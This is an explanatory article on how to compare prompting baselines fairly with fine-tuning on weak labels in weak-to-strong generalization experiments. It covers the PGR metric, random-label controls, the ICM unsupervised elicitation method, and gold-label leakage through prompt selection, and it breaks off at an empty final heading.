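# Fair comparison of prompting with fine-tuning on weak labels

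## What is being compared, and what should the comparison measure?

Weak-to-strong experiments test how well an AI system learns from a less capable supervisor. The systems are language models, which are neural networks trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). This first stage of training is pretraining, and a model with no further training is a base model. Base models learn a lot of arithmetic, science and common sense, but by default they only continue text. To get a base model to mark sums as right or wrong, researchers usually bring out that ability by prompting or fine-tuning.

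Prompting does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. In zero-shot prompting, the prompt contains only an instruction or a question. For a true-or-false task, the experimenter typically ends the prompt with a phrase such as "This claim is" and checks whether "True" or "False" has the higher probability as the next word. In few-shot prompting, a few solved examples come before the question. Fine-tuning uses an optimisation procedure to adjust the weights in small steps over many solved examples, so that the answers given in those examples become more probable.

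An example's label is the answer paired with it. A gold label is one the experimenter treats as correct and measures accuracy against. A weak label comes from a less capable supervisor and is often wrong. Gold labels can be wrong too. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), for example, used the majority vote of four people as the gold label in a task about which of two chatbot replies is better.

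### A weak model in place of a person

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) gave the setup its standard form in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They fine-tune a small model, the weak supervisor, on gold labels, which makes it passable but limited at the task. The weak supervisor then labels a fresh set of examples, and its predictions are the weak labels. They fine-tune a much larger model, the strong student, on those weak labels. They also fine-tune another copy of the large model on gold labels. That copy's accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model could do with perfect supervision. Their tasks were 22 language benchmarks recast as two-way choices, chess puzzles, and predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

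The small model stands in for a human supervisor. If an AI system writes a million lines of intricate code, no reviewer can reliably tell whether the code is safe to run, so any training labels people supply will be weak. This situation is hard to study directly because nobody has gold labels for a task that people cannot judge. With a small model as the supervisor, the experimenter can choose a task that people can judge, hold back the gold labels, and use them afterwards to evaluate the student.

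Burns and colleagues hope that the student will do better than its supervisor because, they argue, the supervisor only has to elicit an ability that the strong model already has from pretraining, not teach it a new one. But if the ability is already there, a decent prompt might also elicit it, without weak labels or training. So prompting is the obvious rival explanation for a good result, and a weak-to-strong experiment cannot rule it out without a prompting score.

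Burns and colleagues describe two ways in which the stand-in is imperfect. First, future models will probably be good at imitating human judgements, including mistakes, whereas today's large models have had little training in imitating small ones. Fine-tuning may therefore look better in the experiments than it would with human supervisors. Second, pretraining text contains many human answers to the benchmark questions or similar ones, which makes the abilities being tested easier to elicit than superhuman ones would be. They conjecture that this second problem inflates the results of prompting more than those of fine-tuning. If they are right, even a flawless comparison on current benchmarks would somewhat underestimate the value of supervision, relative to prompting, for superhuman models.

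A few experiments use people as the weak supervisor instead of a stand-in. Wen and colleagues had five people guess which of two blog posts a man had written. The annotators were right on 60% of the test pairs and only 53.8% of the pairs meant for use as examples, while the language model reached about 80% when its prompt contained gold labels.

All of these experiments divide their data. A model learns from a training set. Experimenters use a validation set to make choices during training, such as when to stop, and a test set for the final measurement. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiments with openly available models, used four sets: one with gold labels to train the supervisor, one with weak labels to train the student, a validation set with weak labels to decide when to stop the student's training, and a test set with gold labels. EleutherAI therefore used gold labels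 to measure the student's final performance, but not to train it or decide when to stop.

### Performance gap recovered has no prompting baseline

The usual summary of a weak-to-strong experiment is the performance gap recovered (PGR). Write W for the accuracy of the weak supervisor, S for the student after fine-tuning on weak labels, and C for the strong ceiling. Then

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{S - W}{C - W}.$$

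A student no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model, they typically recovered about half the gap on the language benchmarks. PGR is still the main number reported. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two human researchers reached 0.23 after a week of tuning, and that a team of AI agents then reached 0.97.

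The PGR formula leaves out how well the strong model does when it is only prompted. If the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 78% and the ceiling 90%, PGR is 18/30, or 0.6, which looks like a success. But if the same large model scores 80% zero-shot before any fine-tuning, then fine-tuning it on the weak labels has lowered its accuracy by 2 points.

The quantity that exposes this is the value of supervision: accuracy after weak-label fine-tuning minus the accuracy of a stated prompting baseline on the same model. With Z for zero-shot accuracy and V for the value of supervision against it, V = S − Z, which is −2 points here. Putting S = Z + V into the formula for PGR splits it in two:

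$$\text{PGR} = \frac{Z - W}{C - W} + \frac{V}{C - W}.$$

The left-hand term is the PGR that prompting alone would achieve. In the example it is 20/30, about 0.67, and supervision contributes −0.07. PGR is positive whenever the student outperforms its supervisor, while V is positive only when the student outperforms the prompted strong model. A student that scores between the two therefore has a positive PGR and a negative V, and this result is easy to arrange by choosing a very weak supervisor.

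A lower PGR can also accompany a larger gain over the student's starting accuracy. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports averages over 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets. The strong student started at 75.1% accuracy, and the weak supervisor, already fine-tuned for each task, scored 4.1 points higher. The student finished 7.4 points above its starting accuracy after training on weak labels and 11.2 points above it after training on gold labels. The PGR computed from these averages is 3.3/7.1, or about 0.46, which is lower than in the invented example even though the student gained 7.4 points from weak labels. A PGR of around a half can therefore occur whether weak supervision clearly helps the student or slightly harms it.

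One remedy is to set the metric's zero point at the strong model's zero-shot accuracy instead of the weak supervisor's accuracy. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, which studies a related problem where the supervision is correct labels on easy questions and the test questions are hard. Their metric, the supervision gap recovered, otherwise has the same form as PGR. They chose this zero point because the unsupervised strong model may greatly outperform the supervised weak one, as it did in their experiments. In the invented example, the metric gives (78 − 80)/(90 − 80), or −0.2, which at least has the right sign, since the fine-tuned model is less accurate than the zero-shot one.

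Any such ratio becomes unstable, though, when prompting already comes close to the ceiling. With a gap of 3 points, a one-point difference due to chance moves the ratio by a third. Reporting percentage points is less elegant but safer. Another option is to keep PGR and score prompting separately. Wen, Qiu and colleagues did this for the experiment with AI agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, where they ran a zero-shot baseline with a highly optimised prompt alongside the training methods that they tuned by hand.

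### Three questions, three baselines

"Prompting" covers several procedures, and the right one to subtract depends on what the experimenter wants to know.

**Do the labels and the training help at all?** The baseline is zero-shot prompting of the same model, which uses no labels. A commercial chat model is a poor substitute for the base model it was derived from, because its makers have already trained it on their own human supervision. (Wen, Ankner and colleagues report results for both, and note that the Llama 2 chat models were trained with nearly 30,000 human demonstrations and 3 million human preference judgements.) The weakness of this baseline is that base models can fail zero-shot for trivial reasons, such as not recognising what form of answer the experimenter wants. The same researchers found that zero-shot accuracy was often no better than guessing on their three main benchmarks,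 even with a highly optimised prompt. A large gain over such a baseline shows that fine-tuning had some effect, but not that the content of the labels contributed much to it.

**Is it better to train on the weak labels or to put them in the prompt?** The baseline for this question is few-shot prompting with weak labels. Someone who has already paid for the labels faces this practical choice, and zero-shot accuracy is irrelevant to it. Burns and colleagues also ran this comparison and found that prompting was competitive with plain fine-tuning for their largest student models.

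**Do the labels carry information beyond the format?** A few-shot prompt shows what the inputs look like, which answers are possible, how question and answer follow one another, and which answer belongs to which input. Only the last depends on the labels being correct. The random-label control isolates the effect of this pairing by keeping the examples and assigning their labels at random.

The random-label control goes back to Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022). *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* tested 12 model variants on up to 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. Replacing the gold labels with random ones lowered performance by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks. Most of the benefit of the examples therefore didn't depend on whether their labels were correct. Using examples drawn from unrelated text lowered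 performance much more, by 3 to 16 points in most of the setups tested.

More recent results make that hard to apply as a general rule. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that random labels recover 53–93% of the accuracy gap between zero-shot prompting and a long prompt full of gold labels. On the chatbot-reply task, a single example with a random label came within a point of few-shot prompting with gold labels. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy levelled off at about 61% with random labels but kept rising to about 68% with gold labels, so the labels did carry information there. On the blog-post task, random labels did significantly worse than no examples.

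*A Systematic Comparison of In-Context Learning Strategies for Peptide Property Prediction* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a harsher test. Flipping the labels in the prompt hurt performance more than leaving the examples out in 22 of 25 combinations of model and task, whereas Min and colleagues found that even prompts with only wrong labels beat prompts with no examples. Flipped labels are not random labels, but damage on that scale means the models were using the labels they got. How much format alone achieves seems to depend a good deal on the model and the task, so an experimenter has to run the control each time rather than rely on a figure from 2022.

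The three baselines fit together. Write K for the accuracy of few-shot prompting with weak labels and R for the accuracy of the random-label control. Then

$$S - Z = (S - K) + (K - R) + (R - Z).$$

The total gain from fine-tuning on weak labels over zero-shot prompting has three parts: the effect of the prompt's format and example inputs, the effect of the information the prompt conveys through the weak labels, and the advantage of training on those labels over prompting with them. Suppose a model scores 65% zero-shot, 74% with random labels in the prompt, 77% with weak labels in the prompt, and 78% after fine-tuning on the weak labels. Of the 13 points gained, 9 come from format and example inputs, 3 from the information in the labels, and 1 from training on the labels instead of showing them in the prompt. A reader who saw only the 13-point total could easily credit all of it to the weak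 supervisor.

The split is easiest to interpret when R is at least as high as Z. Where random labels hurt performance, as on the blog-post task, K − R includes that harm and so overstates what the weak labels add.

### How errors in the two scores combine

So far the accuracies have been correct by assumption. In practice each score can be off, and the value of supervision inherits both errors. Let the true accuracy of a method be what it would reach on average on new examples if the experimenter kept to the stated rules, both about which labels the method may use and about how much effort goes into it. Bias is the systematic difference between the reported accuracy and that true accuracy. (Luck in a single run comes on top.) Subtracting one reported score from the other gives

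measured value = true value + bias in the fine-tuning score − bias in the prompting score.

Because the comparison subtracts the prompt's score from the student's, the same kind of error can push the result either way. In the earlier example, the student scores 78% and the zero-shot prompt 80%, so the true difference is −2 points. Suppose that peeking at gold labels raises a score by 4 points. If the experimenter peeks to decide when to stop fine-tuning, the student appears to score 82%, and supervision seems to add 2 points. If the experimenter instead peeks to pick the best of many prompts, prompting appears to score 84%, and supervision seems to reduce accuracy by 6 points. Peeking in both places gives the correct difference of −2, even though both scores are inflated. The direction and size of the error therefore depend on how much the leaked gold labels added to each score, so knowing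 only that they leaked is not enough to determine either.

The same errors affect PGR differently. The student's 4 extra points raise it from 0.6 to 0.73, but errors in the prompting score cannot change it because the PGR formula does not include that score.

Biases can also be negative, probably most often because the prompt was neglected. Shrivastava and colleagues noticed that the prompts in the experiments of Wen, Ankner and colleagues ended with a stray space. The Llama models normally treat a space as the start of the following word, so text rarely breaks off after a space except before a number, and the stray space made the models more likely to output numbers. Removing it raised the zero-shot baseline's accuracy a little and the random-label baseline's rather more.

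On the blog-post task, Shrivastava and colleagues measured zero-shot accuracy at about 75%, compared with about 65% in the earlier paper. With a long prompt of gold labels, they measured about 78%, compared with about 80%. They are not sure why the results differ, but suspect the prompt format is part of the reason. This leaves supervision about 3 points of room to improve on the zero-shot prompt, down from 15.

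## What have studies found when they ran both methods on the same model?

Burns and colleagues, who introduced the weak-to-strong setup, compared prompting with fine-tuning on weak labels on 7 of their 22 language benchmarks. They used a short instruction for each benchmark. For science questions, they told the model that it would see a question and an answer, and that it should respond with 1 if the answer was correct and 0 otherwise. The zero-shot prompt contained only the instruction and the item to judge. The few-shot prompt added five labelled examples.

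### Five labels against half a dataset

Burns and colleagues first used gold labels for both prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting did badly at most model sizes, then improved steeply. For the largest models, prompting with five gold examples was competitive with fine-tuning on many of the tasks.

In the second round, the labels came from weak supervisors. Small students did clearly better with fine-tuning. The largest students did at least as well with five weakly labelled examples in a prompt as with plain fine-tuning on weak labels, so their S − K, as defined earlier, was about zero or negative when averaged over the seven tasks.

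This is a better result for prompting than it sounds, because the prompt had so little to work with. The fine-tuned student made up to two passes over the weak labels for half of each dataset, and each of those labels was a probability, so it also carried the supervisor's confidence. The prompt held five labels. (Pulling the other way, answers in the pretraining text may have favoured prompting.)

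The content of the labels mattered, since five weak labels gave lower accuracy than five gold ones and better supervisors led to better prompts. But the experiment had no random-label control, so it can't show how much of the benefit would have remained with random labels.

Fine-tuning generally stayed ahead when Burns and colleagues added what they call an auxiliary confidence loss. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student's answer towards the weak label. With the extra term, the student trains towards a mixture:

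$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{weak label} + \alpha \cdot \text{student's own answer},$$

where the student's own answer is its current probability, rounded to 0 or 1. The weight α starts at zero and climbs over the first fifth of training, reaching 0.75 for the largest students. From then on, three quarters of the target is the student's own answer. Across the full set of language benchmarks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

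So the version of fine-tuning that beat prompting relied mostly on the student's own predictions. It also used a small piece of outside information. Its rounding threshold moves so that exactly half of each batch counts as true, which is right only because the experimenters had balanced the classes. The natural comparison would be with a prompt improved in a similar way, for example one filled with the model's own earlier answers. Burns and colleagues compared the method only with prompts that held weak labels. Later work on a different problem, described below, filled prompts with the model's own answers, and those prompts worked very well.

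### Chess students that fell below zero-shot

The chess experiment is the clearest case in the same paper of weak labels doing harm. Each puzzle is a position from a game, and the model has to find the best next move. Burns and colleagues wrote every puzzle as the list of moves leading to the position, which is also how games appeared in the pretraining data, so a model can answer zero-shot by continuing the game. The games in the pretraining data were all between players rated 1800 or higher, so a typical continuation is already decent chess.

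The study fine-tuned each student on 50,000 puzzles that a weaker model had answered. Some students with much weaker supervisors ended up less accurate than the same model zero-shot. This loss is hard to see from PGR alone. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, which suggests that the student learned nothing beyond its supervisor, when in fact it had lost some of the ability it started with.

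Wrong labels may not be the only reason. In a related experiment, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on easy puzzles with gold answers. The fine-tuned models had higher average accuracy than the zero-shot models on the full test set, but did about as well or slightly worse on puzzles rated 2000 or higher. Training had shifted the models towards easy puzzles. A test set made up mostly of easy puzzles would hide that loss, so it matters whether a comparison scores both methods separately on hard examples.

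### Chat models trained on weak answers

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, used the unaltered strong model as a baseline in every task. Their strong students were the commercial chat models GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, and their weak supervisors were open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

In one task, the weak models answered general questions in the voice of a pirate, often with factual errors. One answer said that John Wayne played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, when it was Paul Newman. The researchers fine-tuned the strong models on these answers and had GPT-4o grade the results for content and style. The strong models picked up the style, but their content scores fell well below those of the unaltered model, and fell further when the weak model was worse. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo could list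 words that rhyme with "instruct" before training, but afterwards it replied that it would be instructing the user to come up with some.

The mathematics task is closer to the usual weak-to-strong setup. The researchers fine-tuned three weak models on gold solutions, then trained the strong models on the weak models' answers to two sets of word problems. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, plain fine-tuning did not beat the unaltered model in any of the six combinations of supervisor and problem set, and it often lowered accuracy substantially.

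Using the weak labels in a prompt first worked better. In a method they call refinement, Somerstep and colleagues put some weakly labelled examples in the strong model's prompt, had it write new answers to the remaining training questions, and fine-tuned it on those answers. Refinement raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's mathematics accuracy above the unaltered model's, and in the pirate task it kept content scores close to or above their original level. GPT-4o mini gained little in mathematics even from refined labels.

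Their theory explains why the order matters. They treat the strong model as a mixture of several ways of answering, one of which is the desired one, and the weak labels as a distorted version of the desired one. Plain fine-tuning then amounts to a compromise between the weak labels and the model's starting point. Write a for the squared bias of the weak labels, b for that of the unaltered strong model, and η for how strongly training holds the student near its start. They prove that the student's expected error is at least

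$$\frac{a}{(1+\eta)^2} + \frac{\eta^2\, b}{(1+\eta)^2}$$

plus a further term that is never negative. With η = 0 the student copies the supervisor and the first part is a. With a very large η the student stays where it was and the second part is b. Even the best compromise leaves ab/(a + b), so if both biases are 0.2, the error cannot fall below 0.1 however many weak labels the experimenter buys.

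Refinement avoids this in their model because the examples in the prompt only have to show which way of answering is wanted. Distorted examples can do that nearly as well as correct ones, and the chance of picking the wrong way of answering shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. This assumes that the strong model can already do the task, which is the point in dispute. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) uses the same framework but is less favourable to refinement, because it derives a bias in the student under both methods. The lower bound also only rules out perfect learning. It doesn't show in general that the fine-tuned student does worse than the unaltered model, so the evidence for actual harm comes from the experiments.

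The mathematics result is fairly direct evidence about the value of supervision, though the baseline is a chat model and not a base model, which leaves less for weak labels to add. The pirate task is weaker evidence. The researchers got the weak models to talk like pirates by instructing them to, but never gave the strong model that instruction. A one-line prompt might have produced the style with no loss of accuracy and no training.

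Somerstep and colleagues also tried a rough substitute for the confidence loss, which they couldn't apply directly without access to the weights. They trained GPT-4o mini on two answers to every question, the supervisor's and its own. With Llama 2 as the supervisor, this scored 7.92 out of 10 for content and 2.38 for style on one set of questions, while refinement scored 7.33 and 7.99. The student kept its accuracy largely by not learning from the supervisor, and a benchmark that measures only accuracy would not show this failure.

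Burns and colleagues compared the fine-tuned strong model with the same model before fine-tuning in their chess and prompting experiments, but not in their headline results. Somerstep and colleagues incorrectly write that Burns and colleagues did not make this comparison.

### Closing the gap with no supervisor

Wen and colleagues removed the supervisor. In their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), a base model labels the training examples itself, and the experimenters then fine-tune the model on those labels or put them in its prompt. Although this isn't weak-to-strong training, it is directly relevant to the value of supervision, because any accuracy a model can reach with its own labels shouldn't be credited to a weak supervisor.

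ICM looks for a set of labels D that makes the following score as high as possible:

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled examples}) - I(D).$$

The sum measures what Wen and colleagues call mutual predictability. To compute it, the algorithm hides each label in turn, puts all the other labelled examples in the prompt, and records the probability the model assigns to the hidden label. A set of labels scores well if they all follow one rule that the model can pick up. Labelling every example true would also score well, so the second term, I(D), subtracts a penalty for contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct. The constant α (unrelated to the α in the confidence loss) sets the balance between the two terms.

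ICM can't try every possible labelling because there are far too many. It starts by labelling a few examples, typically eight, at random. Then it repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model given the other labelled examples, fixes any contradictions and computes the new score. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway to avoid getting stuck early with a poor set of labels, but it does this less often as the search goes on.

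The table gives accuracy in per cent for base models from the Llama 3 family. The last three columns show results after Wen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on labels from different sources.

| Task | Zero-shot | Model's own labels (ICM) | GPT-4o's labels | Gold or human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | about 48 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 78.1 (gold) |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | about 60 | 90.9 | 81.9 | 92.0 (gold) |
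| Better chatbot reply (Alpaca) | about 50 | 68.0 | 65.2 | 65.5 (one person's judgement per item) |

On the first two tasks, the model's own labels closed more than 95% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and fine-tuning on gold labels. A weak-to-strong experiment on these tasks could therefore show a gain of nearly 30 points over zero-shot prompting even if the supervisor provided nothing the student couldn't have supplied itself.

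Label errors do affect these models, and the effect can depend heavily on which labels are wrong. Wen and colleagues took correct labels and flipped some at random until they were exactly as inaccurate as the ICM labels. In a long few-shot prompt, the ICM labels worked substantially better. Corrupting gold labels at random is therefore a poor way to imitate a weak supervisor in weak-to-strong work, even if the error rate is right.

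### Which part of the method did the work?

Shrivastava and colleagues suspected that much simpler ingredients explained most of ICM's success, and tested these on the same datasets with similar training settings. They tried the random-label prompt from which ICM starts, and bootstrapping, in which the model's predictions from one round become the examples in the next round's prompt. They also tried bootstrapping with only the most confident predictions, and enforcing logical consistency. None of their methods searched directly for mutual predictability, which Wen and colleagues considered the most important part of ICM.

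Random-label prompts closed 53–93% of the gap in prompting. When the researchers used these prompts to label training examples and fine-tuned the model on those labels, they recovered 62–96% of the gap between the untrained model and one fine-tuned on gold labels. Using bootstrapping and consistency together raised the figures to 83–100% for prompting and 91–99% for fine-tuning.

In bootstrapping, the model first labels a random batch of training examples zero-shot. The experimenter puts eight of these predictions, half "true" and half "false", in a prompt that the model uses to label a new batch. Those labels then fill a prompt of 128 examples for the test questions. On mathematics, it took two rounds to improve performance much. On the blog-post task, one round matched few-shot prompting with gold labels, although random labels had done worse than no examples at all. The poor result with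 random labels evidently didn't mean that the model lacked the ability to do the task.

On the mathematics and chatbot-reply tasks, the researchers removed the contradictions from the model's zero-shot answers and fine-tuned on the rest. This almost matched fine-tuning on gold labels without any bootstrapping, though it did not on TruthfulQA. The consistency rule works because each question comes with several candidate answers, so when the model is confident about one, the rule also determines the others. The researchers applied the rule only to training examples, since a user with a single answer to check could not apply it at test time.

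On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule leaks gold labels. Shrivastava and colleagues found that it groups the answers to each question by their gold labels and requires every answer in a group to receive the same label. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the candidate answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The benchmark labels all four false, so the rule requires the model to give all four the same label. A model that can rule out only Rome therefore labels the other three correctly too. Shrivastava and colleagues kept the rule so that their results would be comparable with the original ones. The effect on ICM is probably limited, since Wen and colleagues got only moderately worse results on TruthfulQA when they removed the rule. Even so, the leak makes the TruthfulQA figures less trustworthy than those for the other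 tasks.

The comparison with ICM is less reliable than the comparison with gold labels. Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code on two datasets and could not reproduce the results. On the chatbot-reply task, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then dropped sharply to about 46% before the algorithm had finished a batch of 256 examples. On the blog-post task, it peaked at about 65% and slowly fell to 60%. They confirmed with Wen and colleagues that their settings were the same, and other researchers told them they had had similar trouble. Reporting the peak would have been unfair, because an experimenter without gold labels cannot know when to stop.

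Shrivastava and colleagues therefore compared their simple methods with the ICM scores that Wen and colleagues had published. Those scores came from prompts with the stray space, which Shrivastava and colleagues' prompts did not have, so some of the simple methods' advantage may come from that difference. It doesn't affect the finding that simple methods come close to gold labels, because Shrivastava and colleagues ran both sides of that comparison with their own prompts.

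Cost is another reason why so few people have checked ICM. Whenever the algorithm considers a label, it has to run the model once for every example labelled so far. With n examples, that averages at least n/2 runs per example and n²/2 in total, or about 33,000 for a batch of 256, and twice as many examples need four times as many runs. On four high-end processors, a batch of that size took hours with the 70-billion-parameter model. The cost of bootstrapping grows only in proportion to n, and it labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes. (Wen and colleagues also describe a faster variant that replaces the long prompts with fine-tuning.)

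### Random labels, from surprise to standard control

All of this work draws on a surprising 2022 result by Min and colleagues about how prompts work, which did not concern weak supervision. Wen and colleagues cite it to justify starting ICM from random labels. Shrivastava and colleagues turned it into a baseline that any method without gold labels should beat.

Min and colleagues also found that performance stopped rising much after about eight examples, whether the labels were gold or random. They suggested that a model picks up the format and the kind of input from very few examples, and that more examples mainly help it learn which label belongs to which input. The mathematics results for Llama fit this rather well, because gold labels kept helping up to 16 examples, while random labels stopped helping after 4. A random-label control with as many examples as the weak-label prompt is therefore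 a reasonable choice, but one with fewer may do just as well.

How the random labels are drawn is worth reporting. Min and colleagues normally gave every possible answer the same chance. When they instead drew labels according to how often each answer was correct, performance with random labels came even closer to performance with gold labels. But those frequencies come from gold labels, so a control built that way is not entirely free of supervision. The problem disappears for true-or-false tasks with balanced classes, and Shrivastava and colleagues got similar results whether they fixed an even split or drew each label independently.

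### More data raises the ceiling

The near-perfect recovery rates hold for small training sets. Wen and colleagues used 2,000 to 2,600 examples per task. More than ten times as many gold labels were available for mathematics and chatbot replies, so Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the comparison on those tasks with about 30,000. Fine-tuning on gold labels improved by about 10 points. The methods without gold labels mostly didn't improve, and some collapsed to 50–55% accuracy, close to guessing, within one or two passes through the data. Labelling everything once at the start, instead of relabelling during training, prevented the collapse, but the extra data still brought no gain. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at this size.

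Their explanation is that a small fine-tuning run mostly elicits what the model can already do, while a large one also teaches it something new. If so, the strong ceiling partly depends on how many gold labels the experimenter used. Suppose zero-shot accuracy is 50%, a method without labels reaches 77%, and fine-tuning on gold labels reaches 78%. The method has recovered 96% of the gap. If more gold labels raise the ceiling to 88%, the recovered share falls to 71%, even though the method's accuracy is still 77%.

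Wen and colleagues found something similar when they trained models to judge a chatbot's replies. With Claude 4 Sonnet as the base model, training with ICM on 5,000 unlabelled pairs beat training on 512 human labels by 6%. It did worse on average than training on 5,000 human labels. On two of the hardest test sets, the model trained on those 5,000 labels scored 66%, while most of the other models scored close to chance.

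Adding weak labels differs from adding gold labels because a student given enough weak labels can also learn the supervisor's mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies this in a simplified mathematical setting and finds that the student's advantage depends on having an intermediate number of weak labels. It also cites large experiments with language models in which adding more weak labels eventually eliminated the advantage. A result for or against weak supervision at 2,000 examples therefore may not hold at 30,000.

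The benchmarks also favored methods without labels, because truth was the most obvious feature of each item and true and false items were about equally common. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built harder datasets and included random-label prompts among the baselines. For one dataset, they added a remark to the mathematics problems saying that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 points. In another, the prompt asked whether a political statement was factually correct, and nearly all the methods' answers tracked the speaker's political leaning more closely than the facts.

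On tasks like these, even a poor supervisor might help, because weak labels could at least indicate which question the experimenter wants answered, but this is a guess. Canavan and colleagues tested only prompting and simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. They did no fine-tuning and had no weak supervisor, so the value of weak labels is still unmeasured on these tasks, where it is most likely to be large.

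### Is the prompted score in the results table?

Researchers disagree about what counts as success. Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalization has happened only if the student beats the same strong model without weak supervision. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use the more common definition, which only requires the student to beat its supervisor. They apply it to hundreds of snapshots of language models taken during pretraining, and find that success appears fairly abruptly once pretraining has gone far enough. Under their definition, this could happen because weak labels become useful at that point, or because the strong model has by then overtaken the supervisor on its own. A prompting score for each snapshot would help separate these explanations.

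Two papers that train on weak labels differ in whether they report results for the strong model without fine-tuning, though two are too few to show which practice is more common. Somerstep and colleagues (ICLR 2025) include the unaltered strong model in their results table. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, list the weak supervisor, seven ways of fine-tuning the student and the strong ceiling in their main results, but no prompted student. A third paper, *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), gives zero-shot and few-shot scores for its students and supervisors in an appendix. These scores are included to confirm that the students start out stronger than their supervisors, but a reader can also use them as a baseline.

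The omission matters for Lang and colleagues because their method depends on how accurate the strong model's own answers are. They train the strong model to predict whether it can answer a question correctly. Where it probably can, they fine-tune it on its own answer, and they use weak labels only for the rest. On BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, the weak supervisor scores 64.9%, the student trained with their method 68.6% and the strong ceiling 89.9%. That is a PGR of about 15%, the best of the seven. If the same strong model scored 70% with a simple prompt, the value of supervision would be negative.

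## What happens when gold labels are used to choose the prompt?

Adding a prompting score to a weak-to-strong results table requires choosing a prompt, usually from several reasonable ones. The obvious method is to try them all on examples with gold labels and keep the most accurate. The table still lists the result as zero-shot or few-shot prompting, because the prompt itself contains few gold labels or none. But choosing the prompt this way uses gold labels, sometimes thousands of them, and raises the score.

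In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) pointed to this in some well-known results. OpenAI's researchers tried different phrasings and numbers of examples to improve GPT-3's accuracy on validation data. They also tuned the prompts for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on the ImageNet benchmark's 1.28 million labelled training images. They reported that tuning the prompts alone improved accuracy by 5%, but still described the result as zero-shot.

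### Tuned, multi-distribution and true few-shot learning

Perez and colleagues distinguish three settings that researchers had all been calling few-shot learning. In tuned few-shot learning, the model learns from a handful of examples, but the experimenter chooses the prompt and other settings on a large labelled validation set. In multi-distribution few-shot learning, the experimenter makes these choices using labelled data from other tasks. In true few-shot learning, the experimenter has only the few given examples, both for the model to learn from and for choosing the prompt and other settings.

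Some researchers argue that few-shot learning isn't few-shot if the prompt was tuned on many more labeled examples. If a prompt contains 5 examples and the experimenter chose it by testing on another 1,000, the method has used 1,005 labels and should be compared with ordinary fine-tuning on 1,005 labels.

They removed the hidden labels to find out how much those labels had contributed. Their main test was LAMA, a benchmark of factual recall with 41 relations. For the relation between a person and their birthplace, for example, the model is given Dante and has to produce Florence. They collected up to 16 wordings for each relation, 12 on average, which were handwritten, paraphrased, or drawn from sentences in Wikipedia. Each prompt also contained five solved examples. They tested nine models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families, with between 82 million and 175 billion parameters.

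The five examples were also the only data available for choosing a wording. Perez and colleagues tried two standard ways of using them. Cross-validation hides each example in turn and checks how well the model predicts its label from the other four. For a wording t and N examples, the score is

$$\text{CV}(t) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x_i,\ t,\ \text{all other examples}),$$

and the lowest score wins. (This is essentially the mutual predictability that ICM uses, with the sign reversed. ICM keeps the prompt's wording fixed and searches for labels, while cross-validation keeps the labels fixed and searches for a wording.)

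The alternative, minimum description length, predicts each label only from the examples that come before it:

$$\text{MDL}(t) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x_i,\ t,\ \text{examples } 1 \text{ to } i-1).$$

The idea comes from data compression. If a model predicts the labels well, sending them to someone who already has the inputs and the model takes fewer bits. A wording that compresses the labels well should also work on new examples. Since the order of the examples affects both scores, Perez and colleagues averaged each score over all 120 possible orders.

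Neither method chose prompts well. The chosen prompts were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best prompt, meaning the one with the highest held-out accuracy. They closed only 20–40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best one. With the largest GPT-3 model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick.

Results also varied a lot around these averages. For most model sizes, the prompt chosen by cross-validation had only about a 56% chance of beating the average prompt, and there was about a 27% chance that choosing this way would lose around 13 points. More data didn't clearly help, at least up to 40 examples, the most tested. Using more computation and favoring prompts with stable scores didn't help either. On three language-understanding tasks with only three or four candidate prompts each, the chosen prompt again usually did worse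 than the best one, and sometimes worse than average.

But the 5–7 points probably overstate what was lost. Perez and colleagues picked the best prompt by its accuracy on 120 test examples per relation and then reported that same accuracy, so some of the prompts they picked will have been merely lucky.

### Optimism and real gain

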